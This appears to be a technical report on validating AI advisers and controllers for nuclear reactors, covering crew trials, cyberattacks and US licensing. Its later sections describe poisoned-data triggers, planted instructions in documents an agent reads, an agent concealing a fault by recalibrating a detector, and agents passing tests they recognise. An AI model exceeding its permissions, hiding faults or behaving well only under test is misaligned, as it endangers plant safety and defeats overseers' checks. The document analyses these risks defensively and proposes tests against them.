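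*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect, the 2002 Halden experiment. Licensed crews worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Crews had higher situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, though the result was at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05).

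Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the procedure software never did. A crew with a working assistant might well handle a stuck valve better, but that doesn't show how the crew would respond if the assistant suggested a wrong step. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, and with only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real loss of performance.

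The point about the software is decisive for AI, but the small number of crews is also a serious problem. If a particular wrong recommendation misled 30% of crews, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that all eight crews in a trial caught it. The Halden results are good evidence that experienced crews can use automated procedures without losing track of what is happening when a valve sticks, but very weak evidence about whether crews would notice if an AI identified the wrong valve.

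### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation because they can't see its work, better displays should help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three full-scope simulator studies with licensed crews. Crews did better in two studies, where the displays showed the activity of individual devices such as controllers, protections and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). The other study found no such benefit when the automation carried out procedures for the whole plant and had its own dedicated displays.

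An AI that plans a response to a fault is more like the procedure automation than a single controller. A display can show a controller's target and valve position at a glance, but a plan with several steps and reasons takes time to read, perhaps when the crew should be looking at the plant. This may explain the result, though the experiment didn't test the explanation. Outside the nuclear field, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that greater transparency did make people more accurate in using automation, but that letting them choose how much to see worked no better than a fixed display. A fixed display is also easier to validate, because every crew sees the same thing.

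### How a control room is validated

In the United States, applicants plan this work around NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing a human factors programme. The guide has four phases. In the planning and analysis phase, the applicant studies past events, divides the work between people and machines, and works out what each task requires and how many people it needs. The design phase produces the displays, procedures and training. The verification and validation phase tests the result, and the last phase covers installation and performance in service.

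The main test is integrated system validation. Crews work through a sample of normal operations, equipment failures and accidents in a full-scope simulator, with the final displays, procedures and staffing. Evaluators decide beforehand what counts as success, such as restoring feedwater before a steam generator dries out, and also measure workload and situation awareness. If a crew fails, the applicant has to find out whether the design, procedures or training caused the failure, correct the problem and test again.

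Integrated system validation is the final trial, held when the design is nearly complete and a basic flaw is expensive to fix. Boring notes that NUREG-0711 equates evaluation almost exclusively with this trial. He and his colleagues choose methods for every phase using a scheme called GONUKE (Guideline for Operational Nuclear Usability and Knowledge Elicitation), in which integrated system validation is one of twelve boxes.

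| Type of evaluation | Planning and analysis | Design | Verification and validation | Implementation and operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: experts compare the design with a standard | Review of design requirements | Review against usability principles | System verification | Requalification against new standards |
| Validation: users perform tasks | Baseline evaluation | Usability testing | Integrated system validation | Operator training and trends in operation |
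| Knowledge elicitation: operators share what they know | Walkthrough of tasks | Feedback on the design | Feedback on performance | Reviews of operator experience |

The baseline evaluation is especially useful for an AI adviser because it can measure how quickly and accurately crews diagnose faults without the AI. Those figures are hard to obtain once crews have become used to it. Usability tests with a few operators and a mock-up can include wrong advice years before the full trial. GONUKE allows a graded approach, in which the effort depends on the risk, so developers don't need to do every evaluation.

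GAINE, the related scheme for language models, replaces the phases with data, development, deployment and monitoring, and divides each evaluation into automated and human checks. Boring distinguishes having people check a model from testing whether people can use it, which developers of AI advisers could easily confuse. An engineer at a desk who rates 500 answers for accuracy is checking the model, but those ratings don't show whether an operator would notice a wrong answer while alarms are sounding. Idaho National Laboratory has evaluated its document-search model MIRACLE for both accuracy and user trust, but high trust is good only if users also distrust the model when it is wrong.

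### What an AI adds to the trial

Crews already practise for equipment that breaks. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) separates elementary automation failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones, which can occur even when the automation does what its designers intended. In a systemic failure, the automation may mask a failed component, operate outside its design limits, work against another automatic system, or give operators misleading support. The main example is the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation followed its design but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A validation trial that only switches the AI off therefore covers the easiest case, because the crew knows at once that the AI is off.

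The most important addition to the evaluation is deliberately wrong advice. Suppose a steam generator is running low on water, but a failed level sensor falsely reads high and the AI recommends cutting feedwater. A separate gauge shows the true level. Evaluators can give some crews this recommendation, others a correct one, and others no AI. They should record how many crews reject the wrong advice in time and how many reject the correct advice, since a crew that distrusts everything would reject both.

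Crews can catch more mistakes in a trial than they would in service because they are suspicious. If one recommendation in five is wrong during the trial, crews soon check all of them, but they won't keep that up in service if only one in 1,000 is wrong. Evaluators should scatter a few mistakes among many correct recommendations and treat a crew's first encounter with a mistake as the best evidence. The trial then needs many crews, which makes it expensive. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of crews catch a particular mistake, 29 different crews in a row must catch it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing the same for 99% would take 299 crews. A plant has perhaps half a dozen crews, so even the smaller trial would need help from other plants. Evaluators can realistically claim only that crews catch about nine in ten mistakes of the kinds planted in the trial.

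The trial should also include silent failures. If an AI's input freezes during steady operation, its display may continue to show normal conditions. Evaluators can freeze the input without warning, introduce a slow leak, and time how long the crew takes to notice either problem. A visible timestamp on the latest reading would help if operators check it.

A late handover tests whether crews can recover when an AI hands back control. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory ran a trial whose design would suit a control room. Twenty-four Army aviators each flew four sessions of simulated tasks, with either voluntary or forced handovers and either clear or opaque displays of what the automation was doing. The researchers measured performance, workload, situation awareness and trust. A reactor version should also vary how many seconds remain before the reactor trips.

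Halden has built a small laboratory called HAMMSAT to study systemic failures. Each operator works alone with one simulated small reactor, in scenarios where automation masks faults or pursues its goals without detecting them. The programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) lists a second HAMMSAT experiment on how operators respond to such failures.

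### One crew, several reactors

Developers of small reactors also want one crew to supervise several units. *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) describes trials in which 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden ran six simulated reactors from one control room. Four crews had two members and four had three. When the researchers made a reactor's power rise abnormally, every three-person crew saw it on the overview display within seconds, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes.

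The larger crews could spare someone to watch all six units, while the smaller ones relied more on alarms. As the scenarios became harder, the two-person crews also dropped some of their checks on each other's actions. Crews of both sizes tended to talk less, and some operators made wrong assumptions about who was doing what. Workload ratings did not differ systematically between the two crew sizes, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

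These trials were exploratory, and the difference may have other causes. The first two crews, which apparently had two people each, received only classroom training, and every crew faced the scenarios in the same order of difficulty. Older results are also mixed. In an experiment from 2000 that Arigi and Eitrheim summarise, four-person crews did better than three-person crews in a conventional plant, but two-person crews did better than four-person crews in a simulated plant with passive safety features. The original researchers credited the control room design. In 2010, three-person crews performed their tasks better with one nuclear process than with two, though their situation awareness was higher with two.

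Average workload understates how hard it is to supervise several reactors. Suppose each of six reactors needs half an hour of close attention once every ten days, at random times. While the crew deals with one, the chance that another also needs attention is only about 1% (5 × 0.5 / 240). But a grid disturbance affects all six at once, and if the same AI model advises on every unit, one flaw could produce the same bad advice on all six. Validation therefore has to include simultaneous faults, which a random sample of operating days would rarely include.

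### An agent that estimates the operator's state

NuHF-Claw, which Xiao and colleagues developed mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a proposal to adjust the AI's role to the person using it. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network reads the plant data and identifies the event.
2. Software converts the written procedure into a path of clicks through the control room screens.
3. A computer model of human attention and memory simulates the operator and estimates how long the steps will take.
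4. A language model assesses the conditions, such as complexity and stress, and helps to estimate the probability of human error.
5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help with minor screen navigation. If it is high, the system can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve them.

Xiao and colleagues tried the framework on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown procedures. They recruited and trained three graduate students, and offered them a bonus for speed to create some stress. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task. The paper later refers to six participants, and it reports about three hours of data, although three people could have produced at most two hours. The researchers report that the simulated operator's times closely matched the participants' mouse movements and that its workload estimates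 agreed with their questionnaires.

This study tested the system's predictions with very few people and no licensed operators. The abstract also claims that the system can constrain unsafe recommendations, but no reported trial tested the safety gate on one. Planned future work includes trials with control room crews, eye tracking to measure the operator's state, and a model of how crew members work together.

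A deeper problem is that the design estimates whether the operator will make a mistake, not whether the AI already has. If the neural network identifies the wrong event, the remaining steps could help a calm, capable operator carry out the wrong procedure quickly. When the operator is overloaded, the gate requires them to approve the AI's suggestions, just when their approval is least useful as a check. The gate may also act too late, since it can take up to 150 seconds to assess the conditions and the feedwater fault left the crew about 60. The estimates could still be useful before a fault, for example to find screens that take eleven clicks to reach and redesign them.

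### Supervision or a design that needs no action

People remain valuable because they can handle events that no developer anticipated. An operator may learn from a maintenance worker's phone call that a valve is stuck closed, when every signal the AI receives shows it open. Operators can also compensate for failed equipment, as at Salem, or make things worse, as at Three Mile Island. A safety case can therefore credit only a specific action that crews have completed in time during trials, not good judgement in general.

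A design that cools the reactor by natural convection, without human action, avoids the risk that operators will lose concentration or defer to the AI. If crews catch nine of every ten mistakes and passive safety handles 99 of every 100 that remain, the two together let through one in 1,000, but only if they fail independently. Passive safety is more plausibly independent of the AI than a crew that gets its information through it. But passive safety doesn't prevent needless trips or wear.

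A plant with passive safety may still need more than a very small crew. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that developers often cite passive safety and automation as reasons for smaller crews, but that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption. The Halden trials with six reactors give some reason for caution about smaller crews.

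How much a plant relies on operators to catch the AI's mistakes should depend on how quickly a mistake could cause harm and how serious the harm would be. Where a mistake could damage the core within minutes, the design should prevent the damage without relying on the crew. Operators can reasonably supervise slower processes, such as sensor drift, wear and the return to power, if they have hours to act and a separate reading to check the AI against. An owner who cuts the crew because the plant needs no human action should not also count the remaining crew as a safeguard against the AI, unless a trial shows that the smaller crew still catches its mistakes.

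## What if inputs are false, software is compromised or an agent exceeds its instructions?

A separate reading helps a crew catch an AI's slow mistakes only if that reading is accurate. Ordinary performance tests assume that readings are accurate, that the installed software is what the developer built, and that the AI will stay within its assigned task. A system can score well on these tests and still fail badly when one of these assumptions is wrong.

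### How a false reading steers a controller

Suppose a learned controller is holding a 3,000-megawatt reactor at 50% power when the neutron detector starts to drift, so that its reading falls another 0.05 percentage points below the true power each day. (The figures are illustrative.) Random noise of a few tenths of a point hides the daily change. The controller withdraws rods slightly to correct the apparent shortfall, so the display still shows 50%. After 60 days the reactor is running at 53%, although nobody has seen an unusual power reading.

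Other measurements would reveal the error. Engineers can calculate power from the flow of water through the steam generators and the heat it gains, and this heat balance would give 1,590 megawatts instead of 1,500. The rods would also be further out than usual for 50% power. The one-rod controller in the earlier example could not raise power to 53% this way, because its stops limit the change to about 2 percentage points.

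A conventional loop with the same detector would make the same mistake, and an engineer could predict it exactly. A learned controller may also use temperatures and rod positions, which now conflict with the detector's reading. Its response depends on its training. If the training data contained no drifting detectors, developers have to test the controller to learn how it responds, because they can't predict it from the network's parameters.

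An intruder can do more than a worn sensor by choosing the errors. Near a given state, small errors *b* in the readings change the controller's output by about

Δ*u* ≈ Σ *w*ᵢ *b*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is how strongly the output responds to reading *i*. Take a controller with eight readings, each with a *w* of 0.3. Independent random errors of 0.5 points partly cancel, and typically change the output by 0.3 × 0.5 × √8 ≈ 0.42. If an intruder gives every error the sign that pushes the output the same way, the change is 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.2, nearly three times as large, and it doesn't average out over time. Each reading is still within its usual noise. Tests with random noise, like those on the simulated microreactor, are therefore weak evidence about deliberate bias.

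### Purdue's detection tests

Researchers at Purdue University have used records from PUR-1, the university's small research reactor, to test AI that looks for false readings. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on normal operation to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. A persistent gap between the prediction and the reading suggests something is wrong. The researchers then inserted readings from real shutdowns into records of steady operation, so that a running reactor appeared to have shut down. They falsified one, two or five signals at a time.

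The reported accuracy was 93%, but this includes the seconds before each injection. The system detected about 80% of the falsified seconds, missing mainly the first ones, before the false power reading had begun to fall. It also flagged 0.8% of the seconds in the main set of normal records, or about 29 seconds an hour, which would be a nuisance if each one set off an alarm.

Dahm and colleagues count an attack as detected if the alarm comes after the error exceeds the detector's threshold, ε, but before it reaches ε_H, the smallest error that causes harm. They treat errors below ε as harmless. But ε depends on the detector and ε_H on the plant, so ε is not necessarily smaller than ε_H. In the drift example, ε_H might be 3 points. The detector uses the last 30 seconds of readings to forecast the next five seconds, in which the drift is about three millionths of a point. The detector might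 still notice a mismatch with the rod positions, but the researchers left drifting sensors to future work.

A second part of the system uses fixed rules to distinguish false data from other anomalies. One rule is that a rod's position should not change while its drive is reported to be still. When only the neutron count was false, every flagged second broke a rule that links the count to its rate of change. When the researchers falsified the rate to match, no flagged second broke that rule, and only about a quarter broke another, which links the rate to rod movements. Falsifying the rod positions as well created a new contradiction, because the signals from the rod drives were still true. The researchers conclude that two violations in a row exclude an equipment malfunction, but a broken position sensor could produce the same contradiction.

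In a replay attack, an intruder records normal readings and plays them back later. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did this to hide damage at a uranium enrichment plant. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, replayed 20 seconds of steady readings five times over records of a reactor trip, on up to six signals. They report identifying the number of replayed signals and the length of the replay with at least 95% accuracy. The drive signals again stayed true in every test. In both studies, the false readings also differed sharply from the true ones, because they faked a large, sudden change in the first and hid one in the second. A mismatch that large is much easier to detect than a small bias.

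### Too little abnormal data

An earlier Purdue project for the NRC tested whether AI could also identify the cause of an abnormal state. In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) used 67 signals from the reactor and 11 from its computers and network. They simulated a trip button that did not work, alone or combined with false data and with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained one forest to separate normal from abnormal reactor data, another to detect network attacks, and a third to determine whether abnormal reactor data were false.

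| Test | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal reactor data, similar to training | 1,246 of 1,252 | 0 of 37,560 |
| False data as the cause, similar to training | 930 of 930 | 0 of 310 |
| Abnormal reactor data, unfamiliar event | 1,179 of 1,540 | 0 of 29,952 |
| False data as the cause, unfamiliar event | 1,541 of 1,541 | 5,981 of 5,981 |

The unfamiliar event combined a network attack with false data on two channels that had carried true data in training. The first forest now missed 23% of the abnormal cases. The third labelled everything as false data, so it found every real case, but the label was useless because a plant relying on it would start a cyber investigation even when a pump had simply broken.

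The network forest failed at first because it had learned to treat a hot processor as a sign of normal operation. The computer's processor had happened to run hotter while Chatzidakis and colleagues collected normal data. When they recorded a new attack on a hot processor, the forest classified everything as normal. They found the problem by inspecting the trees, corrected the signal and got a perfect score. Of the other methods they tried, only single decision trees would have let them trace the problem this way.

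The team had about 56 hours of normal reactor data but only 104 minutes of abnormal data, all of which they made by altering normal records. The records for a trip button disabled by an intruder and for one that had failed were identical except for the label, so no classifier could tell them apart. The report's conclusion that AI can distinguish cyberattacks from other faults therefore applies only to attacks that leave traces other faults don't.

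These detectors did not control the reactor, and the tests don't show what a controller would do with the false data. Chatzidakis has since tested Purdue's semi-autonomous controller with extra sensor noise and a low-level bias, which is closer to the drift example. His slides give no error rates. The published detection tests also assume that the intruder cannot reach the sensors themselves and knows nothing about the AI. An intruder who has stolen the model could search for errors it misses.

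### What autonomy adds for an intruder

Kim and colleagues expect autonomy to enlarge a system's attack surface, the set of points where an intruder could get in or interfere, because autonomous systems add components, communication links and complex software. They also warn that many small reactors will come from factories and be assembled by suppliers, which gives more people access to the equipment. A remote site may have few staff to notice or respond to an intrusion.

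Chatzidakis and colleagues add several routes specific to learned systems, including poisoned training data, altered models and flaws hidden in open-source software. The table combines these concerns with the case of a model that runs in another company's cloud.

| Part | What an intruder could do | Main defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote link | Alter, delay or block readings and commands | Encryption, and a fallback at the plant | Readings falsified before encryption |
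| Cloud service | Take over an account that sends commands | Run the model at the plant | Access by the plant's own staff |
| Training data | Add examples that teach a wrong response | Record the origin of all data and restrict access | Errors already in the source |
| Model file | Change parameters or settings | Check a digital signature before loading | Flaws present when the developer signed it |
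| Supplier | Hide a flaw in a component or an update | Vet suppliers and trace components | Flaws the supplier doesn't know about |

An intruder who poisons the training data can create a hidden trigger, a rare combination of readings that makes the model respond wrongly. Suppose this combination occurs by chance in one demand in a million. A test of 30,000 random demands, enough to support a failure probability of one in 10,000, would have only a 3% chance of including it. But the intruder can produce it at will by falsifying the readings, so the measured failure probability no longer describes the risk.

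A digital signature lets the plant's computer detect changes made to a model after its developer signed it. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the plant's computer recomputes the fingerprint before loading the model. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so the computer rejects the file. The signature should cover everything that affects the output, including the constants that scale each reading. A scaling constant that is 2% too low would give the controller wrong readings, as a drifting detector does, even if the neural network is unchanged. The signature does not detect poisoning that occurred before signing, so the computer would still load a poisoned model with a valid signature.

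Freezing the model so that it can't learn in service also stops an intruder from gradually retraining it with false readings. But Chatzidakis and colleagues expect the model to need frequent retraining as plant conditions change, and they point out that each round gives an intruder another opportunity to tamper with it. The owner therefore has to protect the training computers as carefully as the controller.

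Kim and colleagues recommend that owners assess these risks in four steps: identify the new vulnerabilities, update policies and supplier vetting, add protective measures, and monitor whether those measures work. If they are not enough, an owner can reduce the level of autonomy. For example, the owner can take away a controller's authority to move rods, which is the most dangerous power an intruder could gain through it.

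### Isolation and remote control

The main US cybersecurity rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.54, requires owners to protect the computers and networks that support safety, security and emergency functions. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 explains how to comply. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout recommended in the guide's 2010 edition, which the NRC revised in 2023. The layout divides systems into security levels from 0 to 4, with the strictest protection at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 may only send data outwards. IAEA guidance numbers its levels the other way, with level 1 as the strictest.

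A data diode can enforce this rule in hardware. It has a transmitter on the plant's side and a receiver on the other, with nothing that could carry a signal back. An AI adviser outside the boundary can still work, because it receives the plant's readings and a person decides whether to act on its advice. The diode would block a remote controller's commands, which have to travel into the plant.

Unwanted network traffic has already disrupted nuclear plants. The same paper lists a 2003 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a computer worm made a safety display inaccessible for five hours. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 2006, malfunctioning equipment flooded a network, and an operator had to trip the reactor by hand. Both incidents involved excessive traffic and unresponsive devices, but only the one at Davis-Besse involved malicious software.

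*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-way link that lets the reactor's digital twin send recommendations back, unlike the one-way flow typical of isolated nuclear facilities. The paper includes two-way communication and cybersecurity among its 12 requirements for a nuclear digital twin, but the two are hard to satisfy together. The experiment in which AI helped to move a PUR-1 rod from another state depended on commands sent into the facility, so its success does not show that a power plant could do the same under 10 CFR 73.54, which doesn't apply to research reactors.

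Developers have a strong reason to want such links. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes a future control room hundreds or thousands of miles from the reactors it monitors. The university is studying quantum encryption to secure the connection, so far in simulations based on PUR-1 data. Chatzidakis calls such encryption unbreakable. Even if it is, it protects data only in transit, so the control room would still receive a reading that someone had falsified at the source.

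Encryption also doesn't prevent an intruder from blocking the link. In the tests for the NRC, normal traffic averaged 30 packets of data a second, and the stronger denial-of-service attack raised this to 24,000. If such an attack delays readings by ten seconds while power rises by 0.2 points a second, the controller uses a reading that is 2 points too low. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp, and the plant needs a local fallback that takes over when the latest reading is too old.

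The simplest way to preserve the isolation is to run the trained model on a computer inside the protected zone. Readings can still flow out for monitoring and retraining, and staff can bring in a new version after checking it. An owner who wants to send commands from elsewhere could limit them to a few kinds, such as a power target between 47% and 53%, and have a fixed program at the plant reject everything else. An intruder who took over the link could then move power within that band but couldn't command a control rod directly. The owner would still have to justify this exception to one-way flow. The NRC says novel technologies may require new cybersecurity guidance and a new technical basis for it.

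### An agent that exceeds its instructions

A controller with one numerical output can produce the wrong number, but it can't do anything else. A language-model agent can do more because software connects the model to tools that let it read files, run programs or send messages. An agent that has 20 tools and uses one at each of ten steps can combine them in 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The range of possible actions depends on this connection, not on the type of model. The small language model that writes rod commands is closer to a controller, as long as the surrounding software accepts only rod positions, times and speeds.

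Suppose an owner asks an agent to clear an alarm about a disagreement between two power readings, expecting it to find the faulty detector. If the agent has permission to edit calibration settings, it could instead clear the alarm by adjusting one detector until the readings agree. This would hide the fault, even though every command was valid and no intruder was involved. The AI developer OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents with tools acted outside their authorised scope during tests in 2026.

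Inspecting an agent's permissions can cover every possible sequence of steps, while behaviour tests can cover only a tiny share of them. If the agent's account can't write to the calibration database, no sequence of steps will change a setting through that account. Isolation blocks other routes, such as a shared password or a connection to a second computer with access. In Kim and colleagues' example of a security patrol, the robot is allowed to lock an open cabinet but must never touch the important equipment inside, whatever it concludes about the situation.

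Permissions also limit the damage from false instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so an intruder could write in a maintenance report that the agent should disable an alarm, and the agent might comply. An agent that can only write work orders cannot operate a valve itself, but a technician may close one to carry out its work order.

Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise the test. Suppose a flawed agent exceeds its permissions in 10% of the tasks it treats as real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none, its chance of passing 100 tests in a row is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If it recognises 90% of them, it exceeds its permissions in only 1% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to 37%. If it recognises every test, it will pass any number of them.

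Simulated plants are often easy to recognise because their readings can be too clean. The PUR-1 records contained about 110,000 outliers, nearly all from periods when the reactor was operating, along with gaps, electronic noise and differences between operators. Testers can make the test more realistic by using live readings and the same screens and accounts as in service, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue. This is less of a problem for a frozen controller that only converts current readings into a number, because the same readings always produce the same output, in tests and in service.

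### A test plan

A plan for these failures should specify the result that would stop the trial before testing begins.

| Failure | What testers do | Result that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Shift one reading slowly, then several that share a calibration | The plant leaves its operating envelope before an alarm |
| Coordinated bias | Use full knowledge of the model to choose small errors in many readings | The same |
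| Replay or delay | Repeat old readings, flood the link, then cut it | The controller acts on a reading older than its limit |
| Altered software | Change one parameter, a scaling constant and a software library | Any altered version loads |
| Hidden trigger | Have a separate team plant triggers in copies of the model | Reviewers fail to find them |
| Excess permissions | Attempt every forbidden action from the agent's own account | Any attempt succeeds |
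| Planted instructions | Hide commands in documents and logs that the agent reads | A forbidden action is completed |

The drift, bias and replay tests should run on a simulator connected to the controller, so that false readings affect the controller's actions and testers can see how the simulated plant actually responds. Some kinds of attack should be kept out of the training data, since Purdue's detectors did far worse on an unfamiliar event. As in the trials with crews, detecting 29 attacks in a row would support a detection rate of at least 90%, provided that the attacks are of one kind, chosen at random and caught before they cause harm. False alarms need a separate test during normal operation, where three months without a false alarm would support a rate below one a month.

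Testers should check permissions and isolation on the plant's actual network, with the motors disconnected. A test copy of the network may leave out a forgotten account or spare cable that an intruder or an agent would find.

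## Which United States rules apply before deployment?

The NRC has no regulation specific to AI. An owner who wants to add an AI system to an existing plant follows the same process as for a new pump or an ordinary computer, and the evidence required depends on what the system could do to the plant. The most detailed American requirements for AI control come from the Department of Energy and cover only reactors that the NRC does not regulate. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says both terms refer to the same technologies.

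### Adding an adviser

Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets an owner make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first. The starting point is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it is designed to withstand. The owner needs a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits and required tests. The owner also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

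- make an analysed accident, or a malfunction of equipment important to safety, more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds radioactive material
- depart from a calculation method that the report uses to show safety

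Suppose an AI diagnoses feedwater faults from a one-way copy of the plant's data and shows its results on a separate screen. Installing it would usually need no NRC approval, because the equipment described in the safety analysis report works as before. But a new procedure can change that, even if the software stays the same. If an accident analysis assumes that operators start a pump within ten minutes, and the procedure now requires them to consult the AI first, the owner has to evaluate the effect of the delay. An owner who wants the AI to replace a test in the technical specifications needs a license amendment, however accurate the AI is.

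### A precedent from sensor monitoring

The NRC has already considered whether machine learning could replace a required test. Technical specifications usually require technicians to calibrate safety sensors by hand at every refuelling. In the 1990s, EPRI proposed extending the interval to as much as eight years for sensors whose readings stayed close to monitoring software's estimates.

The NRC accepted the concept in a safety evaluation in 2000. It later published NUREG/CR-6895, a three-volume review of the techniques, including neural networks. The review cited studies in which fewer than 5% of the instruments that technicians calibrated by hand needed any correction. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides by the NRC data scientist who leads much of the agency's work on AI, cites both documents as guides to reviewing modern AI.

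As conditions of the NRC's acceptance, an applicant had to show that three weaknesses would not matter to safety: the software's estimate contains errors, nobody can trace the estimate's accuracy to a calibration standard, and the software checks a sensor only near its normal operating reading. For example, a pressure sensor that is accurate at 155 bar may be wrong at 130 bar, where the protection system relies on its reading.

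The method also keeps some calibration by hand. If a plant has four redundant sensors and refuels every two years, technicians calibrate one sensor at each refuelling, so each is calibrated every eight years. If all four drift together, the software may not detect the drift, but the next hand calibration reveals it.

This is a useful precedent for an AI system that only gives advice, because the NRC was willing to accept a statistical model once other checks limited the effect of its mistakes. It offers much less support for a system that controls the plant, because the monitoring software could not operate equipment and the errors it was meant to detect developed over months.

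### Giving the AI control

If the owner now wants the AI to set the feedwater flow and the turbine's output, the owner has to evaluate the change in writing against the criteria in 50.59, because the safety analysis report describes these controls. Many US plants have used this process to replace analogue feedwater controls with conventional digital ones.

It is harder to show that an AI would make accidents no more than minimally more likely. For illustration, if a feedwater malfunction is expected once in ten years and the owner treats an increase of up to 10% as minimal, the AI may add at most one malfunction per 100 years. Showing this by testing alone would again take 300 reactor-years without a failure.

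No one tests a conventional controller for that long either. In 2018 the NRC issued a supplement to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. The supplement lets owners argue that a digital system of lower safety significance is sufficiently unlikely to fail, and they can cite the system's design, the quality of its development and its operating record. The case for a trained model is weak on all three, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour through the design, the development standards assume that people wrote the program, and AI controllers have no operating record at power plants.

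The owner must also check whether a single fault can now cause what previously required two. The safety analysis may cover a feedwater valve that opens too far and, separately, a turbine valve that does the same. An AI that commands both valves could open them too far at the same time, which would cool the reactor's water more and add more reactivity than either fault alone. If nobody has analysed that result, the owner needs an amendment. Separate hardware limits on the two valves might avoid the problem, as long as the combined effect at those limits stays within the existing analysis.

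When an owner applies for an amendment, NRC staff review the evidence and the public can ask for a hearing. Even if the NRC approves the equipment, a separate requirement governs who may manipulate the controls. After retraining the model, the owner may have to repeat the 50.59 review, since the new version may behave differently. An owner who expects to retrain often would benefit from agreeing with the NRC in advance on the retraining process and the tests each version must pass.

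The NRC may soon relax 50.59. In July 2026 it proposed a package of 17 reforms, according to Power Magazine. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes two that would change 50.59. One would let owners use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The other would let them change calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating the methods and assessing their uncertainty.

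Neither change is specific to AI, but both could affect it. Under one, an owner might estimate that an AI controller adds 0.002 malfunctions a year, although three years of faultless operation can exclude only rates above about one a year. The estimate would be about 500 times lower than that operating record alone supports, so a reviewer would need to see what other evidence supports it. The other change could let an owner replace an older calculation with a machine-learning model without prior review.

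### Guides for safety software

The NRC's software guides apply to safety-related systems, and the feedwater controller is usually not one. They would apply to an AI used in the protection system, or to a monitor that the safety case relies on to stop a dangerous action. A regulatory guide describes one method the NRC accepts for meeting its rules, and an applicant may propose another. The edition of Regulatory Guide 1.152 cited below is from 2023, and the editions of the other six guides are from 2013. Because so many rules are under revision, an applicant should agree with the NRC at the start on which editions apply.

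| Regulatory Guide | Subject | Difficulty with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.152 | Digital devices in safety systems, including a secure development environment | The environment has to include the training data and any pre-trained model |
| 1.168 | Verification, validation, reviews and audits | Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters |
| 1.169 | Control of versions and changes | The record needs the data and training settings as well as the program |
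| 1.170 | Test documents | The documents must explain why the test cases represent the plant |
| 1.171 | Testing of small units of the program | A single neuron has no separate job to test |
| 1.172 | Statement of software requirements | The data determine much of the behaviour |
| 1.173 | Software life cycle | Each retraining repeats part of the cycle |

The right-hand column is an engineering interpretation of the guides, not NRC policy. None of these difficulties amounts to a ban. The version record is easy to extend, but the loss of traceability is a harder problem because it removes much of what an inspector normally relies on.

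The July 2026 package would also add streamlined quality assurance criteria in a new appendix. The current criteria are in Appendix B to Part 50, and the software guides help applicants satisfy them. If the NRC adopts the new appendix, applicants who choose it will have to show which of the existing software checks still apply.

### The review of common-cause failure

NRC reviewers use Branch Technical Position 7-19 to examine common-cause failures in digital equipment. The 2024 revision requires the most analysis for the safety-related systems that contribute most to safety, and less for others. For a protection system, applicants assume that the same software fault disables a function in every channel. They then go through the accidents in the safety analysis, using realistic assumptions, to check whether the plant still meets its limits on radiation dose and damage.

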